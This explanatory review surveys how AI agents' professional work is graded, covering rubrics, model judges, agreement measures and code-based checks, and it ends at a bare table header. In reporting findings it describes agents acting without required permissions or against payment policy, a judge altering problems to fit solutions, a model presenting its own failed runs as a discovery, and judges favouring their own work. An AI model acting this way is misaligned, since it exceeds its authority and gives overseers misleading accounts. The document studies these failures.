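# Automatic grading of the reasoning steps in AI agents' professional work

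## What is there to grade in an agent's work?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that carries out a task over many steps by using tools to search, open files, run calculations and operate other software. Agents now produce long pieces of professional work, such as valuations, legal memos and decisions on individual cases. To check whether the work is sound, experts in the profession usually write a marking scheme, then apply it themselves or have a second language model apply it. Other methods replace the marking scheme with fixed rules run as code, or with a model trained to mark the separate steps of the work.

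Automatic grading is appealing mostly because there is so much work to grade. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations that take an expert seven hours on average, and had other experts compare unlabelled finished products side by side. Each comparison took more than an hour. Tasks have since grown longer. *DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, 2026) set agents 21 assignments from private equity and investment banking that average 27.1 hours of human work, with 84 marking criteria per assignment. It tested 22 model configurations ten times each on every assignment, which required about 388,000 separate verdicts, too many for a panel of bankers to deliver by hand.

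The deliverable is the finished product, such as a memo, a spreadsheet or a code change. The trajectory is the full record of the run: the agent's messages, written reasoning and tool calls, and the tools' replies. Each message or action in the trajectory is a step. A grader can also check the state in which the agent leaves the world, which can differ from what the agent reports. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent ends by announcing a booking, but success depends on whether the database contains a reservation.

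Outcome grading scores only the deliverable or the final state. Process grading scores the steps the agent took to get there, either one at a time or as a whole trajectory.

### An invoice for $56,000

An invented case makes the difference concrete. A company asks an agent to decide whether it may pay a supplier's invoice for $56,000. The agent takes seven steps:

1. It reads the company's policy, which requires a second approval for amounts above €50,000 before anyone schedules the payment.
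2. It reads the invoice.
3. It looks up the exchange rate and finds $1.10 per euro.
4. It converts at 1.15 by mistake, and gets €48,696 instead of €50,909.
5. It concludes that the payment needs no second approval.
6. It schedules the payment.
7. It writes a tidy memo citing all three documents.

Someone who reads only the memo sees an amount, a threshold, a euro figure below the threshold and a conclusion that follows from them. The memo cites three real, relevant documents. To catch the mistake, the reader would have to open the third document and redo the division, which few people do when the answer is already on the page. Even then, the reader would not learn that the agent had found the right rate at step 3 and then used another one. The agent also scheduled the payment before it wrote the memo, so the reader would catch the mistake late.

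The first error, meaning the earliest step that is wrong or harmful, is step 4. Step 5 is a valid inference from a wrong number. Step 6 follows from step 5, but it is the step that breaks the policy. A grader that compares each step with the true answer counts several mistakes, while one that checks whether each step follows from the last may count only one.

Real runs show the same pattern. In a lending task, Hahn and colleagues saw agents calculate a company's debt capacity correctly from the wrong earnings figure. Such an error carries through to fees, valuations and investor returns, so they warn against counting each failed check as a separate reasoning failure. Accountancy examiners handle this by giving credit for later steps that are correct given the earlier error. Expert rubrics for finance agents often give no such credit. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) compares expert-written rubrics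 with generated ones, and one of the reviewing analysts complained that the expert rubrics gave no credit for a step computed correctly from an earlier wrong figure.

An outcome grader that inspects the payment system afterwards will find a payment above €50,000 with no second approval and correctly fail the run, though it won't explain the failure. But on a smaller invoice of $54,000, the same error gives €46,957 instead of €49,091. Both figures are below the threshold, so the payment is proper and the run gets full marks, even though the agent made up the exchange rate.

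An agent can reach the right result while breaking the rules for how the work should be done. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) contains 47 simulated cases, built from real patient-advocacy work, in which an agent has to obtain care for a patient from insurers, clinics and suppliers. Of the 921 runs that reached every required outcome, 254 (28%) broke at least one procedural rule. Claude Opus 5 reached the outcomes in 81.6% of its runs, but it both reached them and kept to the rules in only 52.5%.

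*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) reports a much higher figure for an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of its 58 runs with a perfect outcome score, 48 contained a violation. In one, the agent cancelled a customer's two duplicate flights as asked but never checked that the cancellations had gone through. These rates depend heavily on what counts as a rule. The most common violation in that paper was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which by itself harms nobody. In the patient-advocacy cases, 164 of the 254 runs lacked a permission the agent needed, which is much more serious. The 28% therefore seems a better guide to how much an outcome grade can miss, at least in work with consent rules.

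Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* that any critical use of agents calls for process grading, because focusing on results can hide skipped steps, invented tool use and reliance on outdated knowledge. The argument is weaker for software, where, as Hahn and colleagues concede, the steps matter less once the code passes its tests. Finance has no such tests, and two analysts can reach the same numbers even if one started from entirely wrong assumptions.

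Process grading can also distinguish between runs that get the same outcome grade. *SWE-TRACE* (2026), a system for training software agents, includes a grader that gives each completed trajectory one score, so it can favour the failed repair that came closest to the faulty code. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) instead scores each step. A step gets +1 if it is factually correct and clearly advances the task, which includes spotting and correcting an earlier error. Exploration that leads nowhere gets a neutral mark, because opening the wrong file while looking for the right one is not a mistake.

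### Four graders

A human expert is a qualified member of the profession who reads and judges the work. The expert may rank whole deliverables, as in *GDPval*, or check the work against a list of criteria.

A model judge is a general language model prompted to decide whether the work meets a criterion or to score it. The criteria usually come from an expert rubric.

A rule-based grader is a program that applies fixed checks and always gives the same work the same score. For the invoice, one check would be that no payment above €50,000 enters the system before a second approval is recorded.

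A learned step grader is a model trained on examples of good and bad steps to score new ones. Researchers call it a process reward model. A good one would give step 4 of the invoice case a low score even if no one had written a rule about exchange rates.

Anthropic describes the trade-offs among human experts, code and model judges. Experts set the standard but are slow and expensive. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it fails good work that departs from the expected pattern. Model judges can grade open-ended work, but their verdicts vary from run to run and need calibration against human ones. In practice people combine these methods. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of agents that build financial spreadsheets, uses 129 criteria, some decided by a fixed rule and the rest by a model judge. Vasudevan and colleagues used only fixed rules, so they left out of the grade 134 rules of conduct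 that require a judgment about the transcript.

### The expert rubric and its score

An expert rubric is a list of weighted criteria, written by people in the profession, for judging work on one task or one kind of task. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote rubrics for 1,100 questions in law and finance. Each rubric has between 10 and 30 criteria, each a statement that is either true or false of the answer. Weights run from −10 to +10. An essential element gets 8 to 10 points, and a useful extra gets 1 to 3. Faults get negative weights, from −1 for an irrelevant tangent to −10 for an error that makes the answer invalid or harmful.

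The score is the sum of the points for all the criteria that hold, divided by the sum of the positive points:

score = (points of all criteria met, negative ones included) / (sum of all positive points)

An answer that has every desired quality and no listed fault scores 1. An answer with serious faults can score below zero, but if a model's average over all questions is negative, Akyürek and colleagues set it to zero. Hahn and colleagues instead report the percentage of criteria met. *MBABench-2.0* fixes the weight of each category of criteria in advance, so that splitting a category into many small checks does not increase its weight.

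A short rubric for the invoice might have four criteria. Two careful-looking graders could apply it as follows.

| Criterion | Points | Grader who redoes the conversion | Grader who trusts the memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides correctly whether the payment needs a second approval | +10 | not met | met |
| Gives the value in euros at the documented rate | +6 | not met | met |
| Cites the policy, the invoice and the rate | +4 | met | met |
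| Clears a payment that breaches the policy | −8 | met | not met |
| Score | | (4 − 8) / 20 = −0.20 | 20 / 20 = 1.00 |

Both columns use the same rubric and memo. *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) points out that nobody can directly compute whether a piece of work satisfies a criterion written in ordinary language, so a judge has to decide, and the score depends on the judge. One remedy is to write the answer into the criterion. Akyürek and colleagues require each criterion to contain everything a grader needs to apply it. With the criterion "The memo states that the payment needs a second approval", the trusting grader would have nothing to get wrong, provided an expert had already worked out the answer.

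A rubric can grade an agent's process as well as its output. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), a test in banking, consulting and law, experts wrote roughly four criteria per task, and these apply only to the agent's output. Hahn and colleagues apply their criteria to the deliverable together with evidence from the trajectory. They label each criterion as output, workflow (did the agent find and use the relevant evidence?) or judgment (does the evidence support the agent's assumptions?). For the invoice, a workflow criterion could be that the agent converted at the rate it had found.

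### Agreement, kappa and correlation

Researchers test an automatic grader by having it mark work that qualified people have also marked, then comparing the marks. Most report one of three numbers, which can give very different impressions of the same grader.

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two graders give the same verdict. It is simple to understand but easily inflated. If nearly all the work is good, two graders who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time, even if they can't tell good work from bad.

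Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give, and a negative value is worse than chance. Suppose that two graders mark the same 100 criteria, that each passes 80 of them, and that they agree on 80. The counts must then be these:

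| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A passes | 70 | 10 |
| Grader A fails | 10 | 10 |

If each grader had assigned 80 passes at random, both would pass a given criterion with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and both would fail it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) uses a conventional scale on which this is only "fair" agreement. Agreement is this low because, as the table shows, grader B failed only 10 of the 20 criteria that grader A failed, and failures are the cases that matter in quality control.

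The invented numbers are close to real ones. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) reports agreement of up to 79% between human and model ratings, with kappas between 0.34 and 0.44. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 model judges on a well-known set of paired chatbot answers and found raw agreement of about 85% and a kappa of about 0.48. Chance agreement probably doesn't explain that whole gap. Their raw figure leaves out the pairs that people had called a tie, and if there were only two verdicts, both equally common, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

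Kappa can also mislead when nearly every case gets the same verdict. In *AdversaBench* (2026), two model judges agreed on 87% of 45 items but had a kappa of −0.053, because both gave almost every item a failing verdict, which put chance agreement at about 87% too. With so few passes in the sample, the low kappa doesn't show whether the judges were careless.

Both numbers are hard to interpret without the human agreement level, which is how often qualified people agree with one another on the same work. Two experts who applied the *PRBench* rubrics to the same answers reached a kappa of 0.589, and two of the three model judges tested reached about 0.60 with the experts. For whole deliverables, Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts agreed with one another 71% of the time and that their automatic grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. These graders come close to matching a second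 expert, but that is a modest standard because experts often disagree with one another.

Correlation instead measures whether two graders' scores rise and fall together. The usual version, Pearson's r, runs from −1 to 1. It uses only each score's distance from that grader's own average, so r doesn't change if a grader adds the same number of points to every score. Suppose an expert gives four memos 40, 50, 60 and 70 points, and a model judge gives them 60, 70, 80 and 90. The correlation is 1, even though the judge scores every memo 20 points higher. With a pass mark of 65, the expert passes one memo and the judge passes three, and the kappa of their pass-or-fail verdicts is 0.2.

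Han and colleagues therefore used correlation only as a first filter. Of the 54 models they tested as judges, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those also agreed with the human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another, or better. A high correlation may be enough for choosing the best of several drafts, since adding the same bonus to every score does not change their order. But it is not enough for deciding whether a payment may go out, because that decision depends on the level of the score.

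Model judges also tend to err on the generous side. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compares five model judges with a human expert on 302 answers and finds that four were systematically too generous. Most of the criteria in the paper's rubric describe faults, so an undeserved point usually meant that the judge had missed a fault.

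## Where do expert rubrics and the model judges that apply them fall short?

Expert grading is expensive, and when experts compare whole deliverables, it has to be repeated for every new model, because knowing which of two memos an expert preferred doesn't help anyone judge a third. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on each of 220 tasks and had three experts grade every result. That is 1,980 comparisons per model at over an hour each, or about a year of work for one person.

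Most of the cost of grading with a rubric comes at the start, when experts write it. For *HealthBench*, a test of medical answers that Arora, Wei and colleagues published in 2025, 262 physicians worked over 11 months to produce 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. For *LEXRUBRIC*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) spent about $154,000 on reference answers and criteria for 872 questions about Chinese law. They kept 649 of the questions, so each usable rubric cost about $237. Applying the rubrics cost far less, at about $1.50 per question for each expert who scored models' answers.

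A rubric is easiest to apply when its criteria contain the answer, but that also makes it hard to reuse for other tasks. Writing such a rubric is worthwhile for a benchmark, where many agents do the same task. In a company's own work, each invoice is new. The company could write one rubric for all invoices, but the criteria couldn't contain the answer for each one, so the judge would have to work it out.

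### Experts disagree about particular cases

Even with unlimited money there would be no single expert verdict to buy. Even the 71% agreement among *GDPval*'s experts is less impressive than it sounds, because of how Patwardhan and colleagues calculate it. A verdict counts as 1 if the expert prefers the model's deliverable, 0 if the expert prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Then:

agreement = 1 − |first verdict − second verdict|

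When one rater calls a pair a tie and the other states a preference, that counts as half an agreement, so a grader that called every pair a tie would score at least 50%. The experts' 71% and the automatic grader's 66% should both be compared with that baseline.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed a much larger sample of 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each case being one answer checked against one criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. They agreed on the other 77.5%, but chance alone would produce agreement about 65% of the time, because 77% of all verdicts were "met". Treating every case as having two graders, as 94% of them did, gives a kappa of about 0.36, compared with 0.589 for the experts who applied the *PRBench* rubrics. One likely reason for the gap is that the 34 criteria in the *HealthBench*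 sample apply to many different conversations, whereas each *PRBench* criterion belongs to one question and contains what the grader needs to know.

A few unusually strict or lenient physicians don't explain the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven biggest outliers, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. The choice of criterion explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, depending on the method, while medical specialty and answer length explained hardly any. Most of the disagreement seems to come from particular combinations of an answer and a criterion. Their main figure for this is the 81.8% of variance in verdicts that remains after accounting for the physician and the criterion, but it overstates the disagreement because it also includes ordinary differences between good and bad answers, on which physicians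 may agree completely.

Missing information and ambiguous questions did stand out as a cause of disagreement. A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty in them. Graders split on 13.2% of cases where nothing was uncertain, 13.4% where the medical evidence itself was unsettled, and 28.0% where the conversation lacked information or the question was ambiguous. The odds of a split in that last group were about 2.5 times as high as when nothing was uncertain. Perhaps physicians can agree that the evidence is unsettled and that a good answer should admit it, but each fills a gap in a patient's history with a different guess. The effect is clear, but these labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

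The invoice case could have the same problem. If the policy doesn't specify whether to convert at the rate on the invoice date or the payment date, two careful accountants could reach opposite verdicts on the same memo. Rewording the criterion wouldn't help until someone supplied the missing rule.

Disagreement of this kind limits how well any grader, human or automatic, can score. When two physicians disagree about a *HealthBench* case, any verdict matches only one of them. A grader that always gave the shared verdict when there was one would therefore agree with an individual physician in at most 0.775 + 0.225 / 2, or about 89%, of cases. This also means that a grader that contradicts one expert has not necessarily made a mistake. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that the modest score of GPT-4.1, the model that grades *HealthBench*, reflects the physicians' disagreement more than the model's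 weakness. They may be right, but physicians agree with each other in only 77.5% of cases, well below the 89% limit, so a grader that only matches a second physician could still improve.

No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of this disagreement comes from individual physicians being inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. If graders of AI work are similarly inconsistent, part of the disagreement would remain even with perfect criteria and complete information.

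### Criteria fixed in advance

Experts usually write a rubric with one good answer in mind. In *LEXRUBRIC*, they first write a reference answer and then derive the criteria from it, which makes it easy to mistake a feature of that answer for a requirement. Chen and colleagues reduce the risk by having several experts draft criteria independently before merging them, but the problem remains in their worked example.

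In that example, a mechanic is holding a car until the owner pays for a repair, one lender has a registered mortgage on it, and another lender later took it as a pledge. The question is who gets paid first from the sale of the car. The answer put the three in the right order for the right reasons and earned 26 points, but it earned nothing on three criteria that each require citing numbered articles of China's Civil Code. One requires the answer to cite Article 456 and to state that the mechanic comes before the two lenders. The answer stated this but got no credit for that criterion because it didn't cite the article. Chen and colleagues tell experts in their own guidelines not to combine a citation and a point of law in one criterion. A court might fairly insist on the citation, though the car's owner probably wouldn't.

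*PRBench* has a similar case in a finance question that asks how a bank can keep enough liquid assets through a market shock without a forced sale. One criterion, worth 10 points, requires the answer to name all four listed steps. An answer that names three and gives a sound substitute for the fourth scores the same on that criterion as an answer that names none.

Quality control can narrow a rubric further. Chen and colleagues had a large, a medium and a small model from the same family answer each question, and flagged the rubric if the scores clearly violated the expected order. An AI system then helped repair the flagged rubrics, and experts approved each change. The ordering check catches vague criteria, but it can also flag a rubric because the small model really did answer better.

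Another weakness of a weighted sum is that it can't easily reflect that one failure makes the rest of the work worthless, because each criterion changes the score by the same amount regardless of the rest of the work. For example, suppose the invoice rubric from the previous section is used to grade two new memos. The agent that wrote memo A correctly decides that the payment needs a second approval and documents everything, but then schedules the payment anyway. The agent that wrote memo B holds the payment but leaves out the euro figure and the sources.

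| Criterion | Points | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides correctly whether the payment needs a second approval | +10 | met | met |
| Gives the value in euros at the documented rate | +6 | met | not met |
| Cites the policy, the invoice and the rate | +4 | met | not met |
| Clears a payment that breaches the policy | −8 | met | not met |
| Score | | 12 / 20 = 0.60 | 10 / 20 = 0.50 |

The agent that broke the policy gets the better score. Raising the penalty to −10, the heaviest that *PRBench* (Akyürek et al.) allows, only produces a tie. The penalty would have to be −20 here to cancel all the positive points. A simpler solution is a separate rule that sets the score to zero whenever the agent clears a forbidden payment, though someone still has to decide in advance which failures deserve such a rule.

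### Points for the reasoning in between

Rubrics can give credit for intermediate steps as well as the final result. In *FrontierScience*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had scientists write research problems in physics, chemistry and biology that should take a specialist at least three to five hours. Each problem has a 10-point rubric of this kind, and an answer that earns at least seven points counts as a success. The best models succeeded on 25% of the problems.

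One physics problem concerns waves in a magnetised plasma whose electrons are hotter in one direction than in the other. The solver has to derive the relation between a wave's frequency and its wavelength, then simplify it for a cold plasma. The rubric awards one point for keeping only the first two terms of an infinite sum, one for the general relation, one for its cold-plasma limit and 1.5 for the condition under which the wave becomes unstable. A chemistry rubric in the same collection gives half points, for example to an answer that describes a pattern in the measurements without connecting it to the electronic structure.

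With a rubric like this, a reader can tell an answer that went wrong at the first equation from one that went wrong at the last, but the rubric also rewards a particular route. In the plasma problem, solvers "need only consider" two terms, yet the first criterion requires them to use only two. Someone who kept a third term would lose a point for doing more than the problem asked. The pass mark has the same weakness as the weighted sum, because an answer can miss the instability condition and still pass with 8.5 points.

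Akyürek and colleagues grade reasoning through categories of criteria. In finance, one category, process transparency and auditability, covers whether an answer gives the formulas, reasoning steps, references or supporting data that another professional could use to review, reproduce or challenge it. In law, applying the law to the facts is a separate category from stating the law correctly. Criteria can also reward the order of steps. In the liquidity question, an answer earns seven points if it draws on same-day borrowing first and turns to longer loans only if the bank still needs money. Akyürek and colleagues found that models often reached correct conclusions through incomplete or opaque reasoning, which a rubric covering only conclusions would have missed.

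Both rubrics apply only to the reasoning that appears in the answer, so the invoice memo could earn credit for transparency by showing a neat calculation that uses the wrong exchange rate.

### How well model judges apply expert standards

*GDPval*'s automatic grader doesn't use a rubric. It is a version of GPT-5 that Patwardhan and colleagues adapted to compare two deliverables as an expert would. The 66% figure leaves out 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader often could not handle them or was unlikely to grade them reliably. The grader has no internet access, runs only Python code, and works poorly with sounds other than speech. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for experts.

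The grader and the experts agreed most often on the work of weaker models, because both could easily tell it from human work. As agents improve, more of the comparisons become close, so a grader validated on last year's agents may agree with experts less often on this year's, even if the grader hasn't changed.

Starace, Jaffe and colleagues tested a judge on more technical work in *PaperBench* (2025), where agents try to replicate machine-learning papers by writing and running the code themselves. A rubric breaks each replication into many small requirements. To check their judges, they built JudgeEval, a set of hand-graded attempts to replicate five papers. A 2025 model, o3-mini, reached an F1 score of 0.83 for about $66 per paper. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a judge passes work that should fail or fails work that should pass. The result suggests that a cheap judge can apply a detailed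 rubric to a large body of code, though five papers is a small sample, and both agents and judges have improved a lot since.

In *LEXRUBRIC*, Chen and colleagues compared the verdicts of a fairly small judge, Qwen3.6-27B, with those of three legal experts on six models' answers to 50 questions. The judge agreed with the experts on 79.36% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.589. This is a decent result for a judge that decides one binary criterion at a time, but it still disagreed with the experts on about one criterion in five. Questions have 19 criteria on average, so a typical score contains about four verdicts that a given expert would reverse. Some of these disagreements cancel out in the total score, but each one matters to someone who wants to know whether a particular requirement was met.

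Medicine has the widest range of evidence. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies that used model judges and collected the results of those that reported comparable figures:

| Measure | Studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement with experts | 13 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Correlation with experts' scores | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

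The medians look better than the results in law, but they come from a small part of the literature, and researchers whose judge performed badly may have been less keen to publish. The most common judge was GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The variation between studies is probably more informative than the medians. Judges did well on narrow questions, as in one study where a judge checked 13,290 separate statements in hospital summaries and reached 0.89 agreement. They did worse where the criteria were subjective, and one study of mental-health counselling found agreement of 0.73.

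How accurate a judge appears depends as much on the reference standard as on the judge. Li and colleagues describe one judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. When experts disagree, almost any verdict will match at least one of theirs, so the first figure can mean very little.

### Biases of model judges

A model judge's random errors would partly average out over many tasks, but its systematic errors don't. One of the best-known systematic errors is self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own work or that of related models. *GDPval*'s grader, built on GPT-5, matched the experts' judgments less closely on the output of capable OpenAI models than on that of other companies' models. Patwardhan and colleagues read this as consistent with self-preference, though they didn't run an experiment to isolate it. Self-preference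 may also have affected *FrontierScience*, where a GPT-5 judge scored GPT-5 higher than the newer GPT-5.1 on the research problems. The result surprised Wang and colleagues, but chance or a real difference between the models could also explain it.

Li and colleagues also point out that models from one family learn from similar data and so have similar gaps in their knowledge. A judge may pass an error by a model from its own family without favouring that model, because it doesn't recognise the error either. Hiding which model wrote the work doesn't fix this, but using a judge from another developer may help. Chen and colleagues checked their Qwen judge against three judges from other developers, which put about 99% of model pairs in the same order, so favouritism towards Qwen models probably did not decide the ranking. The human experts, who scored only six of the 18 models, agreed with the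 Qwen judge's order for 90% of pairs. Judges can therefore agree with one another more than with people, which makes their agreement a weak sign of quality.

Judges also reward polished writing. In the studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, judges gave credit for fluent writing that contained factual errors, mistook clear organisation for completeness, and treated a confident tone as a sign of competence. On clinical summaries, some judges' scores tracked expert opinion less closely than those of BERTScore, an older program that measures how similar two texts are. This bias matters for professional work because current agents nearly always write well. In *LEXRUBRIC*, GPT-5.2 scored 86% on clarity and structure but 38% on legal accuracy. The tidy memo in the invoice case is the sort of work that such judges would overrate.

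The Arabic study in the previous section found leniency in four of five judges, and the same bias appears in medical education. Li and colleagues mention an automatic examiner that marked students generously until its designers explicitly told it to be stricter. Adding a sentence to the prompt reduced the bias, but this also means that the pass rate depends on the instruction's wording. Only a comparison with human marks can show which wording is right.

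The wording of the criteria has an effect of its own, even with a perfect judge. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for the correct conclusion and takes away 10 for a misleading claim. An answer with both scores 0 out of 10. Now turn the second criterion around, so that the answer gets 10 points for containing no misleading claim. The same answer scores 10 out of 20, or 0.5. Akyürek and colleagues correct for this in some of their comparisons by measuring how far a score lies between the worst and the best possible result:

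normalised score = (points − lowest possible points) / (highest possible points − lowest possible points)

The first version then gives (0 + 10) / (10 + 10) = 0.5, the same as the second. Their main results still use the simpler formula, so readers can't compare scores between rubrics without knowing how many criteria in each are negative.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed slightly more often on criteria whose wording called for more value judgment, though this explained only about 1% of the variation. They used three models to classify the criteria as factual, procedural or evaluative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified 91% as evaluative and Gemini 3 Pro 71%. Models that classify criteria this differently may well apply them differently too.

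Finally, a judge can perform well on ordinary cases and badly on slightly altered ones. In one study in the healthcare review, Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether medical concepts were valid, and its agreement with human annotators reached a kappa of 0.78. Kappa fell to 0.24 when the researchers altered the concepts. Another judge, built on GPT-4o, was supposed to check solutions to matching problems but instead changed the problems to fit the solutions. Neither failure would show up in a validation study that contains only typical work.

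### Research proposals and office work

Work is hardest to grade when experts can't fully state the standard for it. In August 2026 Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, a test in which models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Over 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

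With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The August result is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and the November results may not represent a real decline. The evidence for a gap between the models and human experts is stronger. General progress in AI has clearly not made models reliable judges of research ideas, even though the same models can solve research problems in mathematics.

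The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own office work, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing charts. People grade the results by hand, to the standards that apply to Epoch's employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarises the October round, in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the criteria on average. Yet Epoch would have sent back every one of those deliverables for revision, or discarded it, if an employee had submitted it.

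Work can earn a respectable rubric score even when its central conclusion is false. In one example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An evaluator could still award points for the design, the code and the write-up. Hong and colleagues also suspect that the models being graded earn their points on the easier criteria. These models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

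In November, Epoch tested six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2, although the two nearly tie on the index that Epoch compiles from benchmark results. Their predecessors had been close on both measures a month earlier. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that they had the same score on office work and index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. So a benchmark index can't replace expert grading, at least when the choice is between two strong models. The models would not have been good replacements for the human graders either, because Hong found that they preferred their own output to better work by people.

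### What rubrics still do better than a single mark

A single overall mark is no better, because it hides the same disagreements and biases. With a rubric, two graders who reach different scores can look for the criterion on which they differ, as with the two graders of the invoice memo in the previous section. A professional who has never seen the work can also dispute the standard itself, which would be impossible if it existed only in a grader's head. When Akyürek and colleagues asked independent experts to review the *PRBench* criteria, the experts considered 93.9% of them justified.

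Rubrics probably help model judges as well. Li and colleagues observed that judges generally came closer to experts on well-defined tasks with explicit scoring levels than on open-ended ones, although the tasks also differed in difficulty. RAND has compared five ways of presenting rubrics to model judges, using four sets of expert-graded work.

The clearest advantage of a rubric is that scores on separate criteria can reveal weaknesses hidden by the total. Kimi K2.6 came first overall in *LEXRUBRIC* with 75.2%, but scored only 42.6% on the criteria for ethics and safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led on those criteria with 72.7% and came sixth overall. Only 500 of the 12,337 criteria concern ethics and safety, so they have little effect on the total. A law firm choosing between the two models would want to see the ethics and safety score separately.

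## What can fixed rules check?

A program can decide some rubric criteria without a judge. For example, it can convert $56,000 into euros at the documented rate and compare the result with the figure in a memo, and the memo's polish won't affect the outcome. It is hard, though, to write a check that passes all good work and fails all bad work.

### Four kinds of check

The simplest check confirms that the deliverable exists, opens and has the required parts. The invoice memo contains an amount, a euro figure, a decision and three citations, so it passes. A search for particular words can also give the wrong result, because a program looking for "second approval" will find it in "needs no second approval". Having the agent enter its decision in a field with fixed options is safer.

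A program can also recompute figures. It would take the dollar amount from the invoice and the rate from the exchange-rate document, get €50,909, and find that the memo's €48,696 is 4.3% too low. A 1% error tolerance would allow for rounding and still fail the memo, but a 5% tolerance would pass it. If the memo stated the wrong rate of 1.15 and the program used that rate, it would also get €48,696 and miss the error.

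A program checks the final state by comparing the files or database records after the run with those a correct run would leave. This check catches the unapproved payment. If someone added the approval after the payment, the final records might look fine, so catching that requires a rule about the order of actions.

When the agent's product is code, a program can run it on inputs with known answers. Suppose the company had asked for a spreadsheet that decides which invoices need a second approval. At an exchange rate of 1.10, an invoice for $56,000 should need one, and an invoice for $55,000 (exactly €50,000) should not. But a spreadsheet with the rate fixed at 1.10 would pass both tests, then give wrong answers for some invoices as soon as the rate changed.

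Different checks catch different mistakes. For the $56,000 invoice and the smaller one for $54,000, where the agent made the same error, the results would be:

| Check | $56,000 invoice | $54,000 invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Memo has all required parts | pass | pass |
| Euro figure is within 1% of the recomputed one | fail | fail |
| Payment system is in a permitted state | fail | pass |

### Turning a written rubric into code

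Writing such checks by hand for every criterion would take a long time. For *ExecRubrics*, published in August 2026, Dhole and colleagues had language models do it. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each translated written criteria into Python functions, one per criterion. They did this once for each benchmark, and the code then scored every response without a judge. In some versions the code could also use existing text-analysis tools, for example to measure reading difficulty or detect negation.

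Code can express logic that a weighted sum can't. An invented rule for the invoice might look like this:

```
euros = invoice amount / documented rate
score = 0

if euros > 50,000:
    if decision is "hold for second approval":  score = score + 10
    if decision is "pay now":                   score = score - 8
else:
    if decision is "pay now":                   score = score + 10

if memo's euro figure is within 1% of euros:    score = score + 6

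if euros > 50,000 and a payment is scheduled
   and no second approval is on record:         score = -8
```

The points available depend on whether the amount exceeds €50,000, a condition that programmers call a branch. The last rule is an override, so if the agent clears an invoice that needs a second approval, a score of −8 replaces whatever it earned elsewhere. This solves the problem with memos A and B in the previous section. Memo A, whose agent scheduled the payment anyway, would now get −8, and memo B would get 10.

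The code Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to grade medical answers has the same structure. If a question mentions symptoms of a possible emergency, an answer gains four points for advising urgent care and loses three for giving false reassurance without that advice. If the user asks for something harmful, a proper refusal gets full marks for carrying out the task, regardless of what the task was.

To test the code, Dhole and colleagues took pairs of better and worse responses to the same question and counted how often the code gave the better one a higher score. Guessing would be right about half the time, and a tie counts as a miss. The pairs from *HealthBench* match physicians' answers with answers a model wrote to fit the wrong rubric. HelpSteer contains chatbot answers to general requests, and ArgQuality contains arguments on disputed issues.

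| Grader | *HealthBench* (255 examples) | ArgQuality (94) | HelpSteer (300) |
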